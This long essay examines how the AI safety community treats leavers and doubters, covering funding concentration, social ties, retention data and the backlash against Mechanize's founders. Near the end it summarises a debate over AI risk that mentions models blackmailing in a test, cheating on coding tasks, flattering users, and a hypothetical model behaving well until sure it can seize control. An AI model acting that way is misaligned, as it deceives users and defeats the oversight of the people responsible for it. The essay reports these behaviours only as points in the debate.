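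The 2024 American presidential election provides a test outside the laboratory. In *Redefining Loyalty*, Loustau and Young (2026) surveyed 89 Republicans who supported Kamala Harris, 340 who supported Donald Trump, and 294 Democrats. Respondents rated their warmth towards each group from -100 to 100. Trump's supporters rated the Republicans for Harris well below zero, and no higher than Democrats. They rated Democrats 3 points higher, with an interval from 7.5 points higher to 1.5 points lower. A Democrat who votes for Harris is an outsider doing the same thing, so a strong black sheep effect should have made the Republican dissenters clearly less popular than Democrats. The dissenters had lost any advantage of being fellow Republicans, but Trump's supporters did not treat them as worse than opponents.

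In both the survey and the experiments, anger at disloyal members also seems to depend more on hostility to the other side than on devotion to one's own. Trump's supporters were kinder to the dissenters if they felt some identification with Democrats, but how strongly they identified as Republicans did not predict their feelings. In Travaglino and colleagues' American experiment, people who disliked the rival group more judged disloyalty more severely, while liking their own group more made no difference.

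### What this predicts for AI safety

Joining a firm that works on AI capabilities is likely to draw more anger than quiet scepticism does, because the recruit resembles a defector to people who see the firm as an opponent. A sceptic who carries on with useful research is still a full contributor in Iannaccone's model, and his colleagues have more reason to value him than a committed believer who does little. That changes if they take his doubts as a sign that he will soon stop working, or if he voices them to legislators deciding whether to regulate AI.

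Reactions to the same move should also depend on what each person thinks of the labs. Someone who regards Anthropic as a place to do safety work will see Carlsmith's new job as a transfer between allies. PauseAI's supporters are more likely to see it as defection, even if they share his fears. The strongest reactions should therefore come from the people most hostile to the labs, who may not be the people most worried about AI.

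A prominent insider will probably attract more anger than a stranger who takes the same job, because he takes more knowledge with him and his name may reassure people who would distrust an unknown engineer. The right comparison is between two founders of the same company, one from AI safety and one from elsewhere. If critics are equally hostile to both, they object to the company. Extra hostility to the insider could be a black sheep effect or a response to the extra harm he can do. The election survey suggests that this extra hostility may not be large.

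Leavers may be surprised to be punished, because they often don't think they have betrayed anyone. On a six-point scale of loyalty to the party, the Republicans for Harris rated themselves 2.26 points higher than Trump's supporters rated them. Trump's supporters were warmer towards dissenters whom they expected to back the party in future, so a leaver who still shares some of the community's aims has good reason to make that clear. Appealing to a higher cause is less dependable. Six weeks before the election, Trump's supporters who thought dissenters were putting country before party felt warmer towards them, but a week before it, those who thought this felt colder.

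Someone who leaves also can't count on his new side to like him as much as it likes its other members. Democrats liked the Republicans for Harris, but 28 points less than they liked fellow Democrats. In both chat-room experiments, participants rated a person who defected to their own group below someone who had stayed loyal to the other group. Travaglino and colleagues mention Shaun Woodward, a Conservative member of parliament who joined Labour in 1999 and met resentment in both parties.

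### Laboratory groups and legitimate anger

The evidence for these predictions is thin. The chat-room groups consisted of strangers and lasted minutes. Long friendship could make people more forgiving of a leaver, or more hurt by him. Most of the studies measured opinions, and someone who calls a leaver selfish may still be willing to hire him. Travaglino and colleagues chose situations in which nobody could belong to both sides, but many people work at a frontier lab and remain active in AI safety, which should soften reactions to some moves.

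Even where the predictions hold, the anger may not be tribal. Suppose several research groups share unpublished results on the understanding that nobody will use them to build more powerful systems. If one researcher takes the results to a capabilities firm, the others suffer a real loss, and if they do nothing about it, people will stop sharing. Van Vugt and Chang cite earlier experiments in which groups cooperated more when they could punish people who didn't contribute. The complaint about "burning of the commons" after Mechanize was founded rests on a shared interest of this sort.

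That defence doesn't justify penalising someone who has only changed his mind. But if a doubter sees only that old friends turned on someone who left, their anger will discourage him as much if it was over a broken agreement as if it was over a changed belief.

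## How much of a member's life does the AI safety community supply?

Anger from former colleagues does less harm to someone who leaves the AI safety community if their salary, friends and home come from elsewhere. The community can supply all of these, along with a professional reputation and a sense of purpose, though probably few members depend on it for everything. The evidence about money is fairly good, but the evidence about the rest is mostly journalism and interviews.

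### Salaries and grants

Most alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, receive funding for their work. In 2024 the technology company AE Studio surveyed 124 of them, along with a larger group of effective altruists, and published the results in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, adds that about 80% of the alignment researchers were receiving some kind of funding for their work, which could be a lab salary, a university stipend or a charitable grant. About 75% had been doing alignment work for more than a year. People who had run out of money and quit were unlikely to answer the survey.

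Anyone who gives up the work loses this income, but a doubter who wants to continue has more to fear, especially if only a few people decide who gets paid. Outside the labs, much of the money comes from one organisation. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), compiled by Manifund, a platform for public grant proposals, lists the main charitable funders. The table gives their spending on AI safety in millions of dollars, and some of the figures are estimates.

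| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Seven smaller funders | 32 | 138 |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of the total in 2025 and will supply about 54% in 2026. Both shares are rough, because the list counts some money twice when one funder gives through another and leaves out what the labs spend on their own safety research. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, counts only technical safety, security and bringing new people into the field. By that count, Coefficient Giving's commitments rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026.

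The falling share makes the alternatives look better than they are. The OpenAI Foundation, now the second-largest funder, owns a large stake in OpenAI and offers safety researchers no way to apply. Manifund lists six funders as open to general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million in 2026, less than 8% of the total. Some of that comes from Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, who is paying $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Coefficient Giving also directs money for other donors, over $200 million across all its causes in 2025 according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, but its staff still have a large say in where that money goes.

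Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, compares the funding situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. His test is whether anyone else could become a grantee's main funder if the present one stopped, and he thinks often no one could. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. Lewars runs a rival advisory service for donors and says readers should discount his argument for that reason. But Coefficient Giving's own account of how it sped up its decisions supports part of his argument, since a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it.

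None of this shows that a funder would stop funding someone for doubting AI risk, and one case suggests otherwise. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it over the previous four years. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million of general support in October, well after its co-founder Jaime Sevilla had become sceptical. However, Epoch AI produces data that both believers and sceptics can use, and a well-known founder is in a stronger position than a junior researcher who depends on one grant after another.

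The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant recommendation in October 2026 because of the recipient's public statements, which it called objectionable and contrary to its values. The case shows that a funder will act on speech, but it can't be counted as a penalty for scepticism because Manifund doesn't report what he said.

Grants to individuals also end for reasons unrelated to anyone's views. The Long-Term Future Fund made between 100 and 200 grants a year until 2024, made only 20 in 2025, and closed in August 2026. An independent researcher who lost his income in that period may have lost it only because his funder was cutting back. If he had also voiced doubts, he and his friends might well have blamed the loss on those doubts.

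### Friends, partners and shared homes

Much of the published evidence on friendship comes from *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving. It describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially rationalists and effective altruists, who sometimes live with, date and socialise online only with one another. According to the article, it would be hard to find a Bay Area safety researcher without close friends or lovers in their own office or at a frontier lab. Romantic and financial ties can also overlap. The founder of one alignment organisation, for example, is married to a senior adviser at Coefficient Giving. If one partner in such a couple publicly changed their mind about AI risk, it could become awkward for the other at work.

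This is a reporter's impression, without counts to support it, and it applies to professionals in two expensive places. Many people who read LessWrong or call themselves effective altruists have few friends in either movement and rarely meet other members in person. They could stop worrying about AI and still see everyone they usually see. The overlap between work and personal life also isn't unique to AI safety. As Transformer points out, academics marry each other so often that they have a name, the "two-body problem", for a couple's struggle to find jobs at the same university.

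Rationalists have lived in shared houses since the community's early days. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* describes the first, Benton House, as a place meant to recruit talented young rationalists. Anyone who lives in such a house could in principle lose a room as well as friends by changing their mind, and Bay Area rents would make the room expensive to replace.

None of the sources consulted documents anyone losing housing after a change of view about AI. The risk is therefore inferred from how some members live, and it would depend on who controls the housing. Housemates can't easily remove someone whose name is on the lease, but someone in housing provided by his employer could lose his job and his home together. A leaver might also move out without being asked, because he is tired of living with people who think his new job endangers the world, and he might not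 later describe that as losing his housing.

Office space is a clearer example of a benefit that people lose when they leave the field. Coefficient Giving funds coworking spaces, and BlueDot Impact, which trains people for AI safety work, is building a campus in San Francisco for more than 200 people. Someone who leaves has no claim to a desk in these places and also loses the lunches and chance conversations there. The evidence for London is thinner, because Transformer names the city as a centre of the field but doesn't describe any specific house or office.

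### Reputation and purpose

Many safety researchers publish their work first on LessWrong or on the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot. Joining the Forum requires "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Informal reputation matters in hiring too. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently recruited a team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on someone he already knows than to vet a stranger.

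A reputation built this way is hard to use elsewhere. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that some established academics think poorly of LessWrong's contributors. A leaver who wants a university job may have years of respected work that a hiring committee won't recognise. He would do better at a frontier lab, where many people read the same forums and may know his name. His old posts stay online, so he mainly loses the benefit of future ones. Readers might also discount his earlier work because of his new opinions, but there is little evidence on how often that happens.

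Purpose is even harder to measure. Brennan interviewed Mike Blume, who was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he entered the rationalist community and lived at Benton House. When he got up tired in the morning, he would remind himself that "the lightcone", rationalist slang for the future of the observable universe, depended on his learning to program. He later said that nobody can live like that forever. He now works as a programmer and donates to AI safety and global health charities, which Brennan calls a common path for rationalists.

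Blume's story doesn't show what losing the belief is like, because he kept his. It does show that a member can give up the most consuming form of the commitment without breaking with the community, and keep the skills he learned. Someone who stops believing altogether will lose more, but he may also find other careers worth considering again. Brennan observes that people who expect extinction soon can find it hard to see the point of being a nurse or a novelist.

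### Small groups that supplied everything

The rationalist community has produced perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs, and life in them differs from life in the wider community. Brennan spoke to ten people connected with such groups. Leverage Research was an organisation that began with theories of psychology and ended with factions fighting each other through occult rituals. Black Lotus was a camp at the Burning Man festival with a domineering leader. The Zizians, a loose group of vegan anarchists, have been linked to six violent deaths. Brennan thinks the wider community works remarkably well on the whole, but Brennan is a rationalist and knew several of the interviewees socially, which helped with access and may also have encouraged a kind view of it.

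Leverage comes closest to supplying everything in a member's life. Its researchers lived together to save money, and they mostly made friends and dated within the group. The organisation provided meals and transport, handled their post, and looked after them when the long psychological sessions it ran brought on a crisis. Many lost touch with people outside, and some of those who left found themselves helpless. Nobody seems to have planned this. Each arrangement was convenient or kind on its own, but together they left people without other support.

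The same group could be easy for one member to leave and very hard for another. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many former members of such groups, told Brennan that a major difference was whether people felt secure enough to push back or leave. Many of those who fared badly were mentally ill, traumatised or short of money, and many were transgender people whose families had cut them off. These members were more likely to be mistreated and had worse alternatives if they left.

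Beliefs also made leaving harder. The leader of Black Lotus taught that everyone acts from hidden selfish motives, and a former member said it took a long time afterwards to trust anyone. At Leverage, secrecy kept the saner research groups from checking the others. Its staff also met disapproval at rationalist parties, where they found they had to justify or apologise for their employer, so they went to fewer parties and lost contact with people who might have helped them get out.

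The parties show how a person can drop out of a social circle without anyone shunning him. Each guest only asks a pointed question about his job. The same could happen outside Leverage, for example to a former safety researcher who now works at a capabilities start-up. He too might decide after a few evenings that he would rather stay at home.

Brennan advises people to keep their work, housing and therapy separate, to have several friends who aren't rationalists, and to be wary of joining a demanding group if they have nowhere else to go. An employee of a safety charity who rents his own flat and still sees his university friends already follows most of this advice. A newcomer who moves to Berkeley on a small grant and lives in a house full of colleagues doesn't follow most of it, even if nothing sinister is going on at his job or in his house.

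### Friends and jobs on the outside

Unlike a closed group, the wider community has no membership roll, no rule that members must shun those who leave, and many ties to people outside it. A safety researcher who joins a frontier lab will probably already have friends there and may know other colleagues from safety conferences, although some community members are hostile to lab staff.

People also move from the labs to safety organisations. The founder of METR, a charity that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, came from a frontier lab, as did several of its researchers. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched a programme to fund new safety organisations, and it hopes that staff at the AI companies in particular will start them. Funding for these ventures ranges from $200,000 to more than $200 million. This recruitment suggests that the safety community does not regard every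 lab employee as a traitor, and that someone who takes a job at a lab may be able to return later.

Higher pay can offset some of the other losses. According to Transformer, the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff is about five times the average doctoral stipend in computer science, so a student who left for a typical technical job there would earn much more. People who already earn good salaries in safety work would gain less. The company that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grant rounds, for instance, has advertised engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000, and Coefficient Giving is funding higher salaries at the organisations it supports so that they can compete for talent.

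Event organisers and grants officers can't count on such offers, and researchers who accept them may not be able to speak freely at a lab either. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of lawyers, policy and communications staff who combed through papers for anything unflattering. He would speak only anonymously because he feared professional retaliation.

The shortage of staff in AI safety work gives competent doubters some protection. Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. The shortage protects a sceptical engineer who builds sound tests for AI models more than it protects a sceptical fundraiser, who must persuade donors of the danger.

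### How many people leave quietly

Effective altruists have tried to count how many people leave their movement, and their figures are the nearest substitute for a count of departures from AI safety. They suggest that leaving is common and usually quiet. Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, reported in 2014 that 1.7% of members said they were leaving each year. Almost three times as many, 4.7%, went silent, meaning that the organisation had heard nothing from them for two years.

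Estimates of retention across the whole movement vary with the method. Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, compared the number of people who answered earlier surveys with the number of 2018 respondents who said they had joined by the time of those surveys, and concluded that about 60% stay for four to five years. This method misses some departures, because early members who first answer a later survey offset people who have left. It also counts people as having left if they have only stopped answering surveys. When Wildeford tracked email addresses instead, only 15% of people who gave one in 2015 gave the same one in 2018, but many had presumably changed addresses. Extrapolating from the Giving What We Can figures gives a retention rate of 74% after five years.

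Committed members leave much less often. Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on ‘value drift’*, went through the 69 people on the list for a 2014 retreat with colleagues and judged that ten had dropped out after six years. Only one of them was among the 24 speakers. From this and five other small sets of data, he guessed how many people would become less involved over five years:

- about 10% of the roughly 500 most engaged and socially integrated members
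- 20% of the top 2,000 or so
- 30% of enthusiasts without many social ties
- 40% of people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge but did little else.

Todd expected friends and colleagues in the movement to be the main thing that keeps people in. His estimates fit that, but they would look the same if the most convinced people made the most friends there. They can't show whether members with many ties stay because they would lose too much by leaving or because they still agree. He made the estimates before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a source of money for effective altruism, collapsed in 2022.

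Someone who disappears from a community's records has not necessarily left it. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA, 2021) looked for 129 people who had said in 2020 that they worked for effective altruist organisations. Automatic matching found 70% of them using its forum, events or other services in 2021. A staff member looked up the other 39 and concluded that only six had left. Most of the rest were still in the same job or a similar one.

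*Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) found that, a year after FTX collapsed, 39% of 398 respondents were less engaged than a year before, while 29% were more engaged. Nearly a third had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting the same ideas or projects, but only 4.3% had stopped working on effective altruist projects altogether. People who had left completely were unlikely to answer, so the true rate of departure was probably higher. Of the 304 people who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 16% said a very important reason was too much attention to AI, other threats to human survival or the distant future. So some members are willing to make this kind of complaint, at least in a survey.

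Drop-out on this scale is not unusual for a social movement. *Retention in EA* suggests that volunteers in Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register black voters in Mississippi, dropped out at a higher rate than Todd estimates for effective altruism, though differences in method make the comparison uncertain.

These figures measure involvement, not what people believed about AI when they left. Someone who gave up on charity evaluation counts the same as someone who stopped fearing extinction from AI. Todd also didn't count people as dropping out when they changed jobs if they still hoped to do a great deal of good and their plan didn't seem badly misguided. A safety researcher who joined a frontier lab to do good could therefore have counted as staying, even if many of his friends thought he had left.

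## How were the founders of Mechanize received when they left Epoch AI?

On 17 April 2025, three researchers from Epoch AI announced Mechanize, a company that aimed to automate the whole economy as soon as possible. Epoch AI depended largely on grants from Coefficient Giving, and many people in AI safety thought of it as part of their community. Unusually for a departure from this community, the founders and their critics argued mostly in public, on X and on the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, so anyone can check what each side said.

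### The announcement

Tamay Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022 and had been its associate director since. Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil had been researchers there. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents to fully automate*, the three planned to build simulated workplaces where AI agents could practise office work, beginning with software development. To show how big the market could be, Mechanize pointed out that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. Dyos (2025) reported in Fortune's *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims* that Barnett had already left Epoch AI, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay about another month.

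Anyone who announced a plan to replace all human workers would have drawn some of the anger. But TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) describes a second complaint, that Besiroglu had damaged the reputation of a respected institute. One of Epoch AI's directors joked on X that a "comms crisis" was just what they had wanted for their birthday. Another user thought the news nearly confirmed that Epoch AI's research had been feeding into frontier labs' work. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a "traitor" and told him that his company was the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI.

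Epoch AI reposted the announcement and wished the founders luck, which some people read as an endorsement. On the EA Forum, one user feared that Mechanize would be another Anthropic, meaning a company that is started by people with ties to effective altruism and ends up making AI more powerful. The user asked others to reason with the founders rather than attack them personally. An Anthropic employee replied that the comparison didn't work, because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well, while Mechanize's claimed hardly any altruistic purpose.

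### Barnett's reply

Barnett replied on the Forum that he disagreed with most effective altruists about whether to speed AI up or slow it down, but still considered himself one of them. He said he still believed in using evidence to do good and in counting the interests of foreigners and animals. In his view, slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than those principles did. As evidence, he said a prominent effective altruist had publicly called him a "sellout and traitor" simply because he had co-founded an AI start-up. Others in the thread identified her as Elmore.

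Some readers defended Barnett, or at least his right to be heard. One called Elmore's post unreasonable and said he judged her for it, not Barnett. Another asked people not to vote Barnett's comment below zero (it stood at -1), although he found the defence unpersuasive. But one critic of Mechanize thought Elmore had only said what a lot of people were feeling, and found that hard to condemn.

They also argued about whether Elmore spoke for anyone but herself. Marcus Abramovitch objected to the word "prominent" because he thought most effective altruists regarded PauseAI as fringe. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs site, lists him among Mechanize's investors, so he wasn't a neutral judge. Others replied that Elmore had organised effective altruists at Harvard and written one of the Forum's most influential posts. They could not agree on how many members shared the feeling behind the insult, and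 a silent doubter reading along would also have found it hard to judge.

Barnett made the argument worse by comparing the backlash to cult behaviour. One critic called this a lazy thing to say about any group that disagrees with you. When another asked what exactly his denials covered, Barnett complained that people were treating an accusation as credible without evidence, and called that "cult-like" too. He later conceded that the phrase had probably "generated more heat than light" and promised to be more careful.

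His questioner also conceded that he would not use "traitor" himself, because the word turns a single act into a permanent trait. He preferred to call the founding of Mechanize a betrayal "of sorts". He said he had pressed so hard because many people, himself included, had once taken assurances from OpenAI and from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, at face value.

### Did safety money pay for acceleration?

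The most serious accusation was about money. One Forum user argued that Elmore was angry because Barnett had accepted funding from people who wanted to slow AI down and was now allegedly using the results to speed it up, not because she objected to start-ups in general. The user admitted not knowing which results Mechanize was using.

Another critic of Mechanize pointed out that this misdescribed the funders. As far as he could tell, they had paid Epoch AI to study trends in AI capabilities without accidentally speeding them up. The first user agreed and corrected the comment. The correction weakened the charge considerably, because donors who wanted reliable information about AI had received it.

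Barnett denied the rest. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with separate investors, and that he had never redirected money that donors had set aside for slowing AI. As far as he knew, the grant that paid his salary did not mention slowing AI. He added that he and his partners did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from their previous jobs in any "substantial" capacity.

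His questioner objected that "meaningfully" was vague, and the wording does leave room for some reuse. The two organisations also worked on similar subjects. Epoch AI has run pilot benchmarks on software engineering and remote work, and such tests can also help people train AI. But the critics identified no dataset, tool or document that had moved from one organisation to the other. Months later a LessWrong user wrote that the founders had basically used Coefficient Giving's money to develop a start-up idea. When asked for a source, he backed down. He had found that they studied the economic effects of automation at Epoch AI, but no sign that they had begun building their product there.

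The founders certainly took skill, reputation and a good sense of where AI was heading with them. Almost every employee leaves with those, so a funder who objects to that would have to object to most career changes.

One commenter thought the question about money was better put to Epoch AI than to the three who had left. In February 2023, Epoch had been raising funds to cover its work until September 2025. If its views changed during that period, donors might have funded it for longer than they would have if they had known, and it might owe them a refund of any unspent money. The commenter didn't claim that Epoch owed a refund, and saw a good argument that donors had got the forecasts they paid for. Someone else asked whether 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that had shifted its focus to AI, should refund its donors too. The two cases are similar in form, yet few people in AI safety would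 have wanted a refund from a charity that moved towards their own cause.

### The environmental lawyer and the timber company

Barnett thought it absurd that past donors could bind him for ever. A commenter replied that his critics needed only a duty with a time limit. Suppose a young lawyer wins a competitive job with an environmental group, which spends years training her and building her reputation. She then uses both to move straight to a well-paid post at a big timber company. Most environmentalists would call her a sellout, and the commenter would agree, even if her contract allowed the move. Governments have similar worries about officials who leave for industry, and often restrict what they may do for a while, to prevent both misconduct and the appearance of it.

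The same commenter would probably not have blamed Barnett or called him a traitor. The lawyer joined a group whose cause was obvious, so by taking the job she let people believe she shared it. Epoch AI's cause was less obvious, and some Forum users had always seen it as an institute that tried to find out what was happening in AI and took no side. Others answered that it had sought donations on the EA Forum, and had sought staff there as late as December 2024, without warning that it might not share most readers' views.

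Barnett had stated his opinions openly, so an employer or donor who read him would not have been surprised by his move. According to one defender, he had argued publicly and at great length against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think AI will very probably kill everyone. In an argument about MIRI, Barnett noted that several people there put the chance of doom this century above 80% without a global pause, while his own figure was below 20%. He has also put the chance that intelligent life dies out this century at around 1%.

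Besiroglu is a harder case because, as a co-founder, he had more say in how the institute presented itself to donors. One critic who was unsure whether Barnett had done anything wrong was fairly sure that Besiroglu had. It is reasonable to judge the two differently, since a founder can mislead funders in ways that a researcher can't. But whether Besiroglu did mislead them depends on what he told them, and the critics had no evidence about that.

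Besiroglu and Erdil would have violated a cooling-off period of any length, since they announced the company while they still worked at Epoch AI, but nobody had asked them to accept one. The timber example is a decent argument for writing such a rule into future contracts, but a weaker one for condemning people who took the job when no such rule existed.

### Burning the commons

The most interesting objection is that Mechanize's three founders damaged trust that the whole field shares. An institute that forecasts AI progress needs staff with different opinions, or it will only confirm what its own founders already think. It also needs outsiders to speak freely to those staff. Both depend on a belief that the people who worry less about AI won't use what they learn to profit from speeding it up. On this view, the harm will fall on sceptics who never planned to start a company, because employers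 will hesitate to hire them and funders will hesitate to support institutes that do.

An Epoch AI employee replied that this attitude was likely to create an intellectual bubble. People will use what they learn for whatever they think best, and the safety community would be badly served if only its own advocates made its forecasts. Others in the thread said that professions often restrict the use of knowledge, as when doctors keep patients' secrets. But a doctor's duty covers specific facts about specific people. A duty never to use your experience against the wishes of those who gave it to you would be far broader. It would also bind the OpenAI employees who resigned over safety and then criticised the company, which few people in AI safety would want.

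In a reply that he had ChatGPT draft and then endorsed, the critic suggested a compromise in which institutes would hire people with any view of the risk, as long as they accepted strict norms about what they do with privileged information. His opponent thought this would fail because a weak norm wouldn't stop anybody, while people who doubted the danger would refuse to accept a strong one, leaving the institute with believers anyway. Another commenter objected that some people expect powerful AI to take decades and still don't want to hurry it. An institute could hire them without risking another Mechanize, but it would still be short of people who think the danger is small.

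The critic also predicted that Epoch AI would now find it harder to raise money, but in 2026 Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended a far larger sum for it than they had given before. A commons can still suffer in ways that don't appear in an institute's budget. For example, a manager may pass over a sceptical applicant without anyone outside knowing.

The exchange also showed that an objection to the founders' new work lay behind the complaint. When an opponent asked what information they had misused, the critic replied that they were "recklessly accelerating AI", a charge that would apply equally to founders who had never worked at Epoch AI. The opponent reasonably asked why the critic had then talked so much about trust, though the critic could have answered that people can object to a project and also mind who is doing it.

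Another commenter in these threads described a pressure in the opposite direction. They worried that optimists about AI can easily find well-paid work that depends on their staying optimistic, and that even an honest person might then find it hard to become more afraid. Fear of losing friends may keep some doubters in the safety community quiet, but people who have left it and hold shares in an AI company have a reason not to reconsider.

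### Jaime Sevilla and the charge of selfishness

Sevilla, Epoch AI's director, was drawn into the quarrel because he had posted his opinions on X, although he was not joining Mechanize. He expected AI to automate nearly all of society by about 2045 and saw a 15% chance that this would be bad for humans on balance. He opposed export controls and favoured faster development. He also wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting, since a ten-year delay could make a big difference to his older relatives' health.

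He said he would refuse to wait a hundred years to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because almost everyone he knew would be dead by then. He would seriously consider waiting if it made the risk a hundred times smaller. He didn't think anyone was really facing that choice, and added that it shouldn't be his to make alone.

A Forum user reported this as an admission that Sevilla supported Mechanize for selfish reasons. The user had wrongly believed that Sevilla was leaving Epoch AI, and withdrew the comment after Sevilla corrected the mistake. Sevilla said he had turned down chances to work at major AI labs because he thought his present job did more good. He considered it normal to put the people closest to him first, and resented having to pretend that he didn't.

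The discussion that followed was about what impartiality requires. Some effective altruists said they were disappointed, because giving everyone's welfare equal weight was one of the movement's core values. Others replied that almost all effective altruists love their own children more than strangers. A subtler objection was that someone whose work might endanger the whole world should be impartial in that work, as a politician should be when voting on a law. But politicians often say they want a better world for their children, and nobody minds, because they can't improve it for their own children alone. Sevilla couldn't speed up medical advances just for his relatives either. His critics could still answer that haste favours older people, who would otherwise miss the benefits, and puts more of the risk on the young.

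So the disagreement was about how to weigh people alive now against people who will live later, and many effective altruists in good standing differ about that. One participant said that nobody would have complained about Sevilla loving his family if he had been more frightened of AI. That is plausible, though it can't be proved. Many people who campaign to slow AI down give their children as a reason, and nobody in the thread called them selfish.

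On LessWrong, others argued over whether Sevilla cared about AI risk at all. One user thought he had rejected that concern as plainly as anyone could. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind answered that people can care about several things at once, and that someone who puts the chance of a bad outcome at 15% is hardly dismissing it. Sevilla's position was hard to classify because he had described it honestly, with numbers and awkward examples, and a vaguer statement would have attracted less criticism.

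Sevilla also explained why colleagues might not know what he thinks. He wrote that he had tried to be open, but he had changed his mind often and it took time to tell people every time. Some doubts, then, go unannounced for reasons other than fear. Another Forum user quoted Sevilla's remark about growing more sceptical and said that he seemed to be growing more sceptical too. He said this during the argument over Mechanize, so he was presumably not afraid to admit it.

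### *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*

In November 2025 the founders attacked their critics' beliefs directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that today's training methods will give AI systems strange goals, and that a system much cleverer than humans would kill everyone while pursuing such goals.

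The founders mainly complain that this theory makes no predictions anyone can check before it is too late. The book's online appendix lists worrying behaviour by existing models, such as blackmail in a test, cheating on programming tasks and flattering users. Barnett and colleagues reply that people do all these things, so such behaviour is poor evidence of alien motives. They also object to the idea that a friendly model may only be playing a part, writing that by the same reasoning a colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everybody.

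They then dispute an analogy with evolution. Natural selection "trained" humans to reproduce, yet humans invented contraception and ice cream, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI developers to get similar surprises. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because evolution can only alter genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime, whereas gradient descent, the standard way of training AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training an AI is more like bringing up a child, and a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

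Finally, they deny that humanity gets only one try. They expect many systems to fall between a harmless one and one that could defeat everybody. These would be powerful enough to cause trouble but too weak to win, much as Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world. Engineers could learn from their failures, as they did with cars and planes.

Critics on both forums thought this last step needed more argument. They argued that however much engineers learn from weaker systems, at some point a system will be able to seize control for the first time, and its earlier behaviour may not predict what it does then. Some dangers, such as a model that behaves well only until it is sure of winning, might not show up in weaker models. Others pointed out that an AI's goals needn't be alien to be dangerous, since an ordinary selfish human with superhuman powers would be dangerous too. The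 two sides mainly disagree about how much the behaviour of today's models reveals about much stronger ones, and the essay doesn't settle that.

The user who first shared the essay on LessWrong called it high-quality and was surprised that nobody had discussed it. One reader guessed that people were ignoring it because the founders had defended their company with bad arguments, and said he had little interest in engaging deeply with anyone who did that. Another thought the founders hadn't posted it there themselves because they expected a poor reception. If these guesses are right, starting the company had made it harder for the founders to get people to consider arguments that Barnett had been making for years.

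At least on the EA Forum, people were still willing to read the founders and argue with them. A user who liked Barnett and colleagues' essay reposted it there on 27 January 2026, and it reached a score of 108, compared with 103 for the thread about the company's launch. One reader found the essay "very angsty" and sensed ill feeling, though he also thought some LessWrong users had attacked the founders too harshly. Another attributed the tone to Yudkowsky, who routinely expresses contempt for people who disagree with him.

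### Mechanize in 2026

The company did well. In a February 2026 job advertisement, *Junior Software Engineer*, Mechanize said it sold its products to the leading AI labs. Its products are simulated tasks that automatically grade a model's work so that the model can learn from the scores. According to Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates*, Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April at a valuation of $500 million and had 30 to 50 employees.

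Google then offered three times that valuation. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported the plan in August. Business Insider reported on 12 September that Google had completed the deal to strengthen its AI programming tools, according to the Chinese news site Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). Besiroglu had been working at Google DeepMind since August.

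These events weaken two of the defences from 2025. Some Forum users had found the outrage strange because start-ups with grand plans nearly always fail, and this one would hardly affect the pace of AI. But a frontier lab was prepared to pay a great deal for it. That doesn't prove Mechanize brought dangerous systems closer, but its customers clearly thought it helped them build better models. An investor had also defended the company by saying he worried less about economically useful AI than about the "geniuses in a data center" that the labs were trying to create. But Mechanize ended up selling to those labs and starting with software engineering, which is much of what AI researchers do. One critic had predicted in 2025 that nobody could automate the whole economy without also helping the labs to automate AI research.

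### What the critics punished

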